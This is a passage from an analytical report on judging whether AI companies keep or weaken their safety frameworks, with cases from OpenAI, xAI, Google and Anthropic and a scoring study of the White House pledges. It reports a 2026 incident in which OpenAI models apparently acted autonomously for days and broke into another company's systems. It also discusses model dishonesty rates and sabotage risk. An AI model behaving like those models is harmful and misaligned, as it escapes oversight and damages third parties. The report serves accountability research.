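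If unclear wording counts against its author, OpenAI loses by its own account, because it says the clause was ambiguous. It had ten months to fix the clause, and it announced the lenient meaning together with the first model to which the strict meaning would have applied. Mowshowitz, who believes that OpenAI broke its framework, concedes that there is something uncomfortable about this result, because it punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. That is a reason to state the verdict carefully and credit OpenAI for the disclosure, but the author of a text still shouldn't be able to choose its meaning once the text becomes inconvenient.

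Asking whether anyone relied on the promise gives the weakest result. AI Lab Watch expected the safeguards only "probably", and thought the framework was too weak to constrain OpenAI anyway. Readers of the system card have a stronger complaint. OpenAI says in the introduction that the High rating is "activating the associated safeguards", and anyone who stopped there would have assumed this meant all of them. Gallagher contrasts this with the admission much later in the document. This is a fair criticism of the system card, but it doesn't show what the framework required.

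The evidence best supports the conclusion that OpenAI did not show it had complied. The claim that OpenAI broke the law goes further, because a court would have to adopt the literal reading or reject the judgment of OpenAI's experts about autonomy. Nobody outside the company was responsible for deciding this before the release. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group has the final say, and OpenAI's leadership appoints its members.

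### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Some promises need very little interpretation. xAI's August 2025 framework required a model to have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" before deployment. MASK is a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose dishonesty rate was 71.9%, according to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025).

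This is a breach if the promise is taken literally. AI Lab Watch pointed it out, and Drew reported it in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. xAI did not mention the threshold in the model card. It said that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It also said that people could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot, and gave this as its reason for running most of its usual safety tests. Gallagher writes that xAI justified the release by saying that the threshold did not apply to a coding model, which isn't quite what xAI wrote.

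xAI's reasoning is an appeal to purpose, and it is not absurd. MASK tests whether a model lies in answer to questions, which matters less if people use the model mainly to edit code. Even a severe critic of the framework, writing in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, says that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". If so, exceeding the limit did not make the model much more dangerous. But the purpose can also support the opposite verdict. xAI adopted the limit to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, and Gallagher argues that this risk is greater when a model acts on a computer than when it chats. Microsoft's *Grok Code Fast 1* page, which describes the model for the company's cloud customers, reports that Microsoft's own evaluations found it less safe than the other models it offered through the same service.

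This case should be judged by the promise's words. A numerical limit is useful because it can be applied without arguing about its purpose, and xAI gave up that benefit the first time the limit was inconvenient. It could have written an exception for coding models, either originally or when it updated the framework on December 30, but the update kept the limit in the same words and stated no exception beside it (xAI, 2025). xAI also presented the new version as its framework under SB 53, so a similar release today could break the law as well as a promise.

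Even a numerical limit can be ambiguous. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* page lists a later xAI model's dishonesty rate as 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. The framework doesn't specify which rate counts. The rule against the author is useful here because customers can use the model in either mode and xAI could easily have specified one. Under that rule, the 63% rate counts and the model exceeds the limit.

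A scorer can also get a number wrong. Gallagher says that xAI went on to release Grok 4.1 Thinking "with an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". She almost certainly means a dishonesty rate of 49%, since xAI's limit is on dishonesty and "just below the threshold" makes sense only on that measure. The website LLM Stats' *MASK* leaderboard lists the model at 0.510, which fits if the site is counting honest answers. On that reading, Grok 4.1 Thinking complied by one percentage point. But a model that was honest only 49% of the time might well have exceeded the limit, so a reader who took Gallagher's wording literally could conclude that xAI had broken its promise again.

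### "A material increase in performance"

Google's promise was much vaguer. According to Gallagher, Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to an evaluation whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

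The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and that for seven days Google had pointed people to the evaluation of the older model.

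Most people would call a rise of 53 points "material". Google could answer that the score is for one kind of puzzle, and that a model can get better at puzzles without getting better at designing weapons or attacking computers. The comparison may also exaggerate the update's effect, because its baseline is the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro rather than the previous Deep Think. These points raise real doubts about what the phrase covers, but since Google chose the phrase, a scorer can reasonably resolve them against Google and conclude that it owed an evaluation.

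Google says that it carried out an evaluation. The commitment, as Gallagher quotes it, is to evaluate, not to publish, so the literal reading favors the company if Google's second answer is true. A private evaluation can also serve the commitment's purpose, which is to find dangerous abilities before users get them, although outsiders then have to take Google's word for it.

Google does worst when judged on reliance. Its first answer gave people reason to believe that it had already evaluated the system they were using, which was false if Gallagher's inference about the underlying model is right. The evidence that Google gave a misleading answer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it broke its framework, though even the charge of misleading people depends on an inference from the timing of two releases.

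### What counts as "Critical"?

The breakout that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 involved two models, which also broke into another company's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Critics asked whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

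A model reaches Critical if it can find and build, with no human help, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about.) It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

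Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, that "a plain reading" would put the models over the threshold. But he acknowledged that the flaws the models exploited might not cover "all severity levels", and that the definition might require something more serious, such as control over the core of an operating system.

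His concession applies only to the first route, because the second doesn't include the phrase "all severity levels". But the first route also requires that a model can break into "many" critical systems. One attack on one company doesn't show that, so on a literal reading the incident falls short. The incident comes closer to meeting the second route. Whether the models met it depends on how new their strategy was and how well defended the target was, and OpenAI gives no test for either.

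The promise's purpose favors the critics. OpenAI explains in the framework that it fears models that could hack military or industrial systems, or its own infrastructure, and that it wants to stop before building one. Waiting for proof that a model can break into everything would defeat that purpose. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that if this incident did not cross the line, OpenAI needed to "say much more" about how the threshold works. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold, and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

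In the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok Code Fast 1, the literal reading favored the critics, and the companies appealed to what they had meant or to how people would use the model. In the July case, the literal reading favors OpenAI, and the critics have the better argument from purpose. Someone who switched between literal and purposive readings could therefore find against OpenAI in both February and July, or clear it both times. A scorer can avoid this by applying the rules in the same order every time: first the words, then the purpose to choose between meanings the words allow, and the rule against the author only if doubt remains. Reliance is then a separate check on what the company told people. In July, this order supports "possibly Critical, and OpenAI should explain its rating", but not a flat statement that OpenAI broke its promise to halt.

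The incident also revived the argument about misalignment safeguards. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, which looks like long-range autonomy. "Where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. Both OpenAI's reading of the clause and its critics' reading require safeguards for these models, so the company could no longer use its February defense. The remaining question is whether OpenAI actually had the safeguards in place. The experts Nolan interviewed doubted that it did, but they could not prove it.

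On August 7 the company went further with a newer model, Astra, which had not been involved in the incident. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company introduced stricter security controls and paused the activities that did not yet meet them, but it did not halt all work on the model. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, with a system that can trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous actions. In February it had only reviewed actions afterwards.

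Whether this kept the promise to halt also depends on how the promise is read. Under the framework, the halt applies once a model has reached Critical, and OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule this out. In February, however, it had treated the same degree of doubt as enough for a High rating. The halt also needs to last only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The new controls may have been those safeguards, but OpenAI did not call them that in its announcement. It had also written in the framework that it would "expect to further update" the document before any model reached Critical. Although this was not a promise, its purpose was clearly to have the rules ready before the model, and OpenAI did not have them ready in time.

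Later that month OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company had by then paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment, and was keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. The new version could make autonomy an explicit condition of the misalignment safeguards, as OpenAI said in February it would, and explain what "all severity levels" means. But the April 2025 version was in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, so a scorer still has to judge that release by it.

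## When a policy is rewritten, what counts as a weakening?

A scorer can judge a release by the framework in force that day, but when a company replaces its framework, a tracker has to decide whether the new promise is weaker than the old one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case for studying this. It was the first framework of its kind, and Anthropic published at least nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The July 2026 version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) includes a change log that goes back to the first version, so readers can compare the actual changes with Anthropic's description of them.

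### The promise in 2023

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. The policy required stronger security before Anthropic trained such a model, and stronger protections against misuse before Anthropic released it.

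Under the pause commitment, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the capabilities arrived before the safeguards. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, though Anthropic expected most changes to be "incremental". Anthropic also said it might loosen the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help to stop it. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible.

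A competitor with poor safeguards would not have met that description. Anthropic also said in a footnote that it would measure a model's risk against a world without other companies' AI models, because the fact that those models posed a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The footnote concerns when a model can move down a level, so it isn't a direct promise to pause while others carried on. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole promise depended on what competitors did.

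### The exception grows

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in October 2024. On its first page, Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under the detailed rule, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would still "pause training" until it had that security and had established that it was sufficient.

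The exception was now in footnote 18, next to the procedure for changing the policy. It applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

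Anthropic's new exception is an escape clause, a provision that lets a company relax its promise if rivals do not match it. The 2023 exception had required something close to a global emergency, while the new one required only a dangerous competitor. The old exception also required Anthropic to consult governments before acting, and the new one instead required it to lobby one government. METR had suggested a clause of this general kind in 2023, but Anthropic left out METR's condition that a company first exhaust other ways of preventing the risk, including intensive lobbying.

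The footnote's broader exception was probably the most important weakening before 2026, but Anthropic's change log doesn't list it among the "most notable changes" in version 2.0. Anthropic wrote in the log that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A tracker that relied on the log would have recorded the pause commitment as unchanged. This error is a missed breach, a verdict that a commitment holds when the company has weakened it.

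### Two small edits in 2025

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including tests for its warning signs, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. The aim was to always have rules for the next model without having to write all the rules at once. By version 2.0 of the policy, the promise was less direct. Anthropic would check a model against the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it, which it could only do if the thresholds existed.

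Anthropic dropped the promise altogether in March 2025, in version 2.1. It explained in the change log that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On the web page where it announces revisions, Anthropic (2026) described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the one it had replaced.

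The loss was smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic did part of the work it no longer promised to do. In the same version, it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction, and it split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. But the old promise had a deadline and a product that outsiders could look for, while a company can keep a promise to reconsider its thresholds just by meeting to discuss them.

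The other edit narrowed the security standard. Under version 2.0, the ASL-3 standard covered theft of the model's weights by Anthropic's own employees, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, so an insider who fit either description was no longer covered. From May 14, 2025, for example, the standard did not cover a skilled engineer acting alone. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections later that month.

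Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the threat it had in mind was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards) was more likely to cause than theft of the weights. Second, few employees could steal the weights. The first reason fits poorly with the 2023 policy, where Anthropic justified the security rules by the risk that a malicious or careless actor would deploy a stolen model. An employee who took the weights could pass them to such an actor.

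Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0, gives some support to a kinder reading. He says people inside the company had understood the old standard differently, and some believed it covered sophisticated technical staff with authorized access to the weights. He thinks that goal was unrealistic in the time available. This suggests that the edit settled a real confusion, but Anthropic settled it in favor of the standard it could meet. Anthropic called the edit "a minor revision, amending a footnote", but it would be more accurate to say that Anthropic narrowed the standard just as the standard was about to matter, and published its reasons for doing so.

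### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated February 24, replaced most of the text. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on all AI developers together. If a careful company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

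Anthropic therefore divided its old commitments into two groups. Some are plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. The rest became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix retains a duty to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until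 its own protections are at least as good.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out that the new policy reverses the default. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors fell short, but it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

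The default matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, lacks adequate safeguards for it and can't tell how careful its rivals are. Under version 2.0 it would have had to pause, because it would have lacked the facts needed to use footnote 18. Version 3.0 doesn't require a delay in this case, since the duty to delay arises only with evidence that Anthropic doesn't have. Anthropic expects that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to tell whether one of the situations applies, so the new duty may be absent in the most likely circumstances.

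Another loosening attracted less attention. Under the old policy, a model crossed a threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to make a case for how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. The only one left for AI research was much higher: two years' progress in a single year.

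Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it judged that its policy didn't require one. That counts in Anthropic's favor. But as Williams and Freund note, the company no longer commits to making the case that the old threshold required.

Anthropic published four more versions by July, and none restored the pause commitment. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remained free to pause when the policy did not require it to. In version 3.4, the July text, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the situations in the appendix. Every company is free to pause, so these statements show something about Anthropic's attitude but add no obligation. Version 3.2, however, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

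It can be hard to tell whether a change weakens or strengthens a policy. In version 3.3, Anthropic revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0, a model had to be able to "significantly help" a capable team. Now it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, which sounds harder to reach. But the revision also lowered the damage the weapons must threaten, from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level.

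### Five verdicts on one document

TIME reported version 3.0 under a headline saying that Anthropic "drops flagship safety pledge", and the Future of Life Institute used the phrase "moving goalpost". Both descriptions are fair, but they refer to different things. TIME's headline is about the pause commitment as people knew it, which the new text no longer contains. The institute was criticizing the series of revisions, and the insider footnote is at least as good an example of a moving goalpost as the rewrite is.

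Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, have mixed views on Anthropic dropping the commitment. Their first reaction was negative, and they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they stress that it did not lower any existing protection, and they value the promised new documents. They also think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain a commitment it won't follow.

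Williams and Freund worry less than other critics about the pause commitment, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. That doubt is reasonable as a forecast, but a tracker shouldn't use it to measure a change in the text, because a scorer who disregards promises they never believed won't record their removal. Williams and Freund also see some value in the old promise even if Anthropic would never have paused, because it made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more embarrassing.

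Karnofsky agrees that the move away from pausing unilaterally is the biggest change in version 3.0, but he calls the earlier commitments "implied". He says Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily think the company had bound itself to pause alone, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that. He thinks such a promise was never a good idea, and he would have designed a much less ambitious first version if he had known people would treat later changes as dishonorable.

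Habryka, the AI Lab Watch designer who had defended publishing rough scores, replied that this didn't match what he had heard. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. By his account, when he asked them about an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward, which he believed Anthropic had broken, they answered that any such promise was vague, but that the scaling policy was explicit and he should hold the company to it. At most, they said Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more. Nobody told him the policy applied only if competitors adopted something similar.

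### Who is right about the original promise?

The published texts settle part of this dispute. Karnofsky's "always" is too strong, because in 2023 the only exception was for an extreme emergency. His description fits the policy only from October 2024, when footnote 18 appeared. Williams and Freund make the same mistake in their main text by calling the commitment always conditional, although they describe the narrower 2023 clause correctly in a footnote.

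Anthropic's account of the old policy conflicts with Karnofsky's. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it had previously committed to making its models acceptably safe "without regard to" what its competitors did. That overstates the case in the other direction, since footnote 18 made other developers' behavior a reason to lower the safeguards. But Habryka's understanding wasn't eccentric, since Anthropic described the policy in much the same way on the day it gave up the commitment.

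An earlier statement also supports him. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to a British government initiative, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect". "Unilaterally" might mean only that no one had forced Anthropic to adopt the policy. But Anthropic would hardly have singled out the pause commitment to a government if it considered pausing a minor or merely implied part of the policy.

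The texts can't show what employees said in private or what Anthropic's leaders intended. Several kinds of evidence could:

- Dated messages, recruitment materials or recordings from before February 2026 would show whether employees called the policy binding. The dates matter, because an employee who said so in early 2024 was describing a stricter text than one who said so in 2025.
- Minutes from the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust in autumn 2024 might show whether Anthropic broadened the exception deliberately, and whether anyone thought the public should know.
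- Financial plans would be especially revealing. Anthropic promised in 2023 to prepare for a pause, so a budget that allowed for one would suggest that its leaders took the commitment seriously. If no such plan ever existed, Anthropic was already neglecting part of the policy long before it rewrote it.
- People who took jobs, gave money or supported legislation because of the commitment could produce records from the time. Karnofsky says that he has seen many claims of this kind but few specifics.

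On the public evidence, ordinary carelessness by competitors would not have excused Anthropic from the promise it made in version 1.0 of its policy in 2023. Anthropic made that promise conditional in October 2024 but kept the unconditional wording on the policy's first page through version 2.2. The 2026 rewrite was therefore a large retreat from version 1.0 and a smaller one from version 2.2. People who track these changes should state which version they use as the baseline, or readers will disagree about the size of the change without noticing why.

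### One rewrite, six results

The label "weakened" also hides what changed. Compared with version 2.2, version 3.0 did not move in a single direction.

| Dimension | Before the rewrite | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringency: how much protection Anthropic promises | Security against theft by states at higher capability levels | The same security is only a recommendation for the industry | Weaker |
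| Scope: which dangers and models count | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Adds sabotage by AI systems and regular reports on some internal models; drops radiological and nuclear weapons | Mixed |
| Conditionality: when the promise applies | Pause by default, with an exception for dangerous competitors | Delay only if Anthropic leads or its competitors are also careful | Weaker |
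| Specificity: how exactly Anthropic describes its duties | Named safety levels, though it never clearly defined the higher safeguards | Broad safety arguments for future models, plus concrete near-term goals | Mixed |
| Transparency: what Anthropic tells outsiders | Summaries of its assessments when it deploys a model | An overall risk report every three to six months, with its reasons for proceeding | Stronger |
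| Current practice: what Anthropic does now | ASL-3 protections in place | The same protections in place | Unchanged |

Some of these entries are debatable. The near-term goals are in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic says they are "not hard commitments". The gain in transparency is also limited, because Anthropic writes the risk reports itself and chooses what to redact. It must commission an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. Williams and Freund conclude that the company will be "grading its own homework" in the meantime.

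Even so, the table shows why reasonable people could reach opposite verdicts. Someone concerned about much more dangerous future models will look at stringency and conditionality and conclude that Anthropic weakened its policy, while someone asking whether users face more risk today will look at current practice and find no change. A reader who sees only "weakened" may wrongly assume that Anthropic removed safeguards it had been using, even though the verdict is correct about its promises.

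Adding the rows together would be misleading. Two dimensions are weaker, one is stronger and the rest are mixed or unchanged, so a scorer who counted them equally might report a slight decline. But a risk report can't replace a duty to stop, because Anthropic could report that a model is dangerous and continue to deploy it. "Dropped its pause commitment, kept its current safeguards and promised more reporting" is a far more useful description than "weakened".

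### When is a loosening a lesson?

The opposite mistake is to excuse every loosening because the company has learned something. Karnofsky wants people to judge revisions on their merits, without presuming that a looser rule is worse. He has a point, since some rules are bad and companies need to be able to correct them. He also argues that the old policy put unhealthy pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments.

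But a pause commitment matters only when pausing is expensive, and by then the company will always have learned something new about the expense. If that counts as a lesson, the company can abandon any commitment without breaking it. Judging whether a change is justified also requires evidence about risks, costs and alternatives, most of which the company holds. Trackers who give the company the benefit of the doubt each time will record a series of reasonable updates and miss that the original promise has disappeared. This error is as serious as calling every edit a betrayal, and it is harder to detect because nobody complains when a verdict is too lenient.

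Anthropic's changes to its testing schedule show how difficult it is to decide what counts as a weakening. In 2023 it promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The tests were also meant to give early warning, with a sixfold safety buffer before a model became dangerous.

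In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the fixed buffer its policy required. In the new version of the policy, it extended the interval between tests to six months and removed the fixed buffer. It explained that the shorter interval had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones, and that nobody could yet calculate a buffer with confidence.

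These lessons are plausible, and a three-day delay is trivial. Outsiders know about both shortfalls only because Anthropic reported them. But in each case Anthropic missed a requirement and then relaxed it. With the insider footnote and the threshold for automated research, it also loosened a rule that was about to apply or was becoming hard to satisfy. This timing is suspicious, but it is weak evidence of bad faith, because companies also discover flaws in a rule by trying to apply it.

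What a company tells readers about a change is better evidence than the timing of the change. Anthropic explained the new testing schedule openly, including the embarrassing part. It also explained the insider exclusion, and critics can dispute that explanation. But it did not announce the broader escape clause in its change log. It announced version 3.0 prominently, but Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy for removing radiological and nuclear risks.

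SaferAI reports the same problem across the industry, with some companies' commitments weakening over time without clear justification. This finding combines a judgment about the direction of a change with a judgment about the reasons for it, and a tracker should record the two separately. The insider exclusion is a weakening with a reason that outsiders can examine, while footnote 18 is a weakening that the change log omits. Labeling both only as "weakened" would treat a company that explains why it weakened a commitment the same as one that hides the change.

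A tracker also needs to compare the full texts itself. Anthropic's list of versions includes redlines, which mark every change from the previous text, for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.3. It includes none for version 2.0, where Anthropic broadened the escape clause, for version 2.1, where it dropped the promise to define the next level, or for version 3.0, where it dropped the pause commitment.

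## What does it mean when a company says nothing?

A tracker can compare two versions of a policy only if the company has published both, and scorers often have less to work with. A company may never have disclosed whether it follows a practice, or it may have removed a promise from its website. It may publish its safety report weeks after releasing the model, or leave a scorer's questionnaire unanswered. All of these can lower its score, but they are evidence of different things. Publishing a report late can itself break a promise, while ignoring a questionnaire usually doesn't.

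### A promise disappears from a website

In early March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the page where the company reports on its voluntary commitments, no longer listed its 2023 pledges to the White House. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the missing text included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to do research on bias and discrimination. The page still listed other pledges, on AI-generated sexual abuse images. President Trump had recently revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and several technology companies had removed language about diversity from their websites, so a political motive was easy to suspect.

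Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the removal was unintentional. "This isn't a change in substance," he wrote, adding that Anthropic still followed the pledges and was working on a fix.

The Midas Project was right that the text was gone, but concluding from its removal that Anthropic had abandoned its pledges would have been a false alarm, because a company can't cancel a promise to a government by editing a web page. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the pledges survived the end of Biden's order. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues.

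Clark's reply proves only that Anthropic hadn't renounced the pledges, not that it was keeping them. The removal did some harm whatever the motive, because the page existed to help outsiders check on the pledges. Anthropic now archives the hub's contents every six months, starting with the first half of 2025. The archives should make a lasting removal easier to spot, but they might not show that a pledge was removed in March and restored in May.

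Automated monitoring can also produce false alarms. In September 2026 ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that records changes to companies' web pages, logged the "removal of several linked system cards" from OpenAI's safety page. The four missing entries had been the last on the list, and the same edit added a "Load more" button where the list now ended, so OpenAI had most likely moved them behind the button. ConductAtlas mentioned the button and rated the change as low severity, but anyone counting only removals would have recorded four.

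OpenAI made a much larger deletion in October 2026, and announced it. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presented a new version of the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company had reorganized the guidance around five values, such as honesty and minimizing harm, and removed most of the detailed guidance on style. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the public where they disagreed with the new version.

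In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and concludes that they are similar in philosophy and practice, and that the firmest limits on the model's behavior are unchanged. But he objects to calling the retired material "style", because it included sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI also moved a rule about controlling side effects from a level that users can't override to one that they can. It recorded the move in its changelog, and the practical effect may be small.

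A tracker that measured how much text was deleted would score OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic, because OpenAI removed far more. A more useful test would be whether outsiders could hold the company to the deleted text. Anthropic's pledges were promises, whereas the Model Spec describes behavior that OpenAI is working toward. The company says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A tracker could fairly say that OpenAI dropped some stated aims and described the change too mildly, but not that it broke a commitment.

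### Scoring the White House pledges on public evidence

Wang and colleagues examined whether companies had kept the White House pledges. They covered sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that used the pledges' own wording, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 if the researchers found documents sufficient to show it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The documents had to date from before the end of 2024 and come from the company itself, so news reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count.

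Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The two agreed 75.6% of the time. Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute publishes a figure of this kind. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss would agree about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the pledges' vague wording.

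OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average was about 53%. For protecting model weights it was only 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.)

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their method, which is that a company could keep seven of the eight commitments without leaving any public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting was a promise to publish anything. They still think it is appropriate to count silence against a company, because the pledges were prominent and public and the companies say they support transparency. They also think it is fairer to use only companies' own documents, because each company then controls its score by deciding what to publish.

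Their best argument is that companies could probably reveal more without harming themselves. At least one company had published enough to pass each of the three indicators on weight security. Anthropic indicated that it had an insider risk program, and OpenAI and Microsoft said they used secure research environments and controlled access to them. If these companies could say that much safely, others probably could too.

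Wang and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they write that the companies show "systemically poor performance" on securing model weights. They measured what companies had published about their security, and a company with excellent security might publish very little about it.

The same problem affects their indicator on sharing information with governments. To pass, a company had to share information that was not public, but the researchers also needed public evidence that it had done so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. A company that briefed officials in confidence and never disclosed it publicly would have scored zero, the same as one that never spoke to them.

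Having nothing to disclose helped companies in one area, watermarking. Those without audio or image models got full marks because they had nothing to watermark, which helped raise the average score to 92%. Wang and colleagues did not apply this rule to weight security, although they acknowledge that the commitment seems inappropriate for companies that mostly don't develop models.

Silence is stronger evidence in the case of bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report flaws. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment. A company has good reason to advertise a bounty, because nobody will try to claim a reward they haven't heard of. If a careful search doesn't find one, the company probably doesn't offer it.

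### How much should silence lower an estimate?

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the difference between bug bounties and weight security. Suppose that 70 out of 100 companies follow a safety practice, and that only those 70 can disclose it. The table compares what happens if 60% of the 70 disclose it with what happens if only 10% do, as may be the case for security details.

| Out of 100 companies | 60% of followers disclose | 10% of followers disclose |
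|---|---|---|
| Follow the practice and disclose it | 42 | 7 |
| Follow the practice but stay silent | 28 | 63 |
| Don't follow the practice, so have nothing to disclose | 30 | 30 |
| Share of silent companies that follow it | 28 of 58 (48%) | 63 of 93 (68%) |
| Average score if silence counts as zero | 42% | 7% |

Before a search for evidence, the chance that a given company follows the practice is 70%. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 48% in the first case but only to 68% in the second. In general, if a share *p* of companies follow a practice and a share *d* of those disclose it, the chance that a silent company follows it is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

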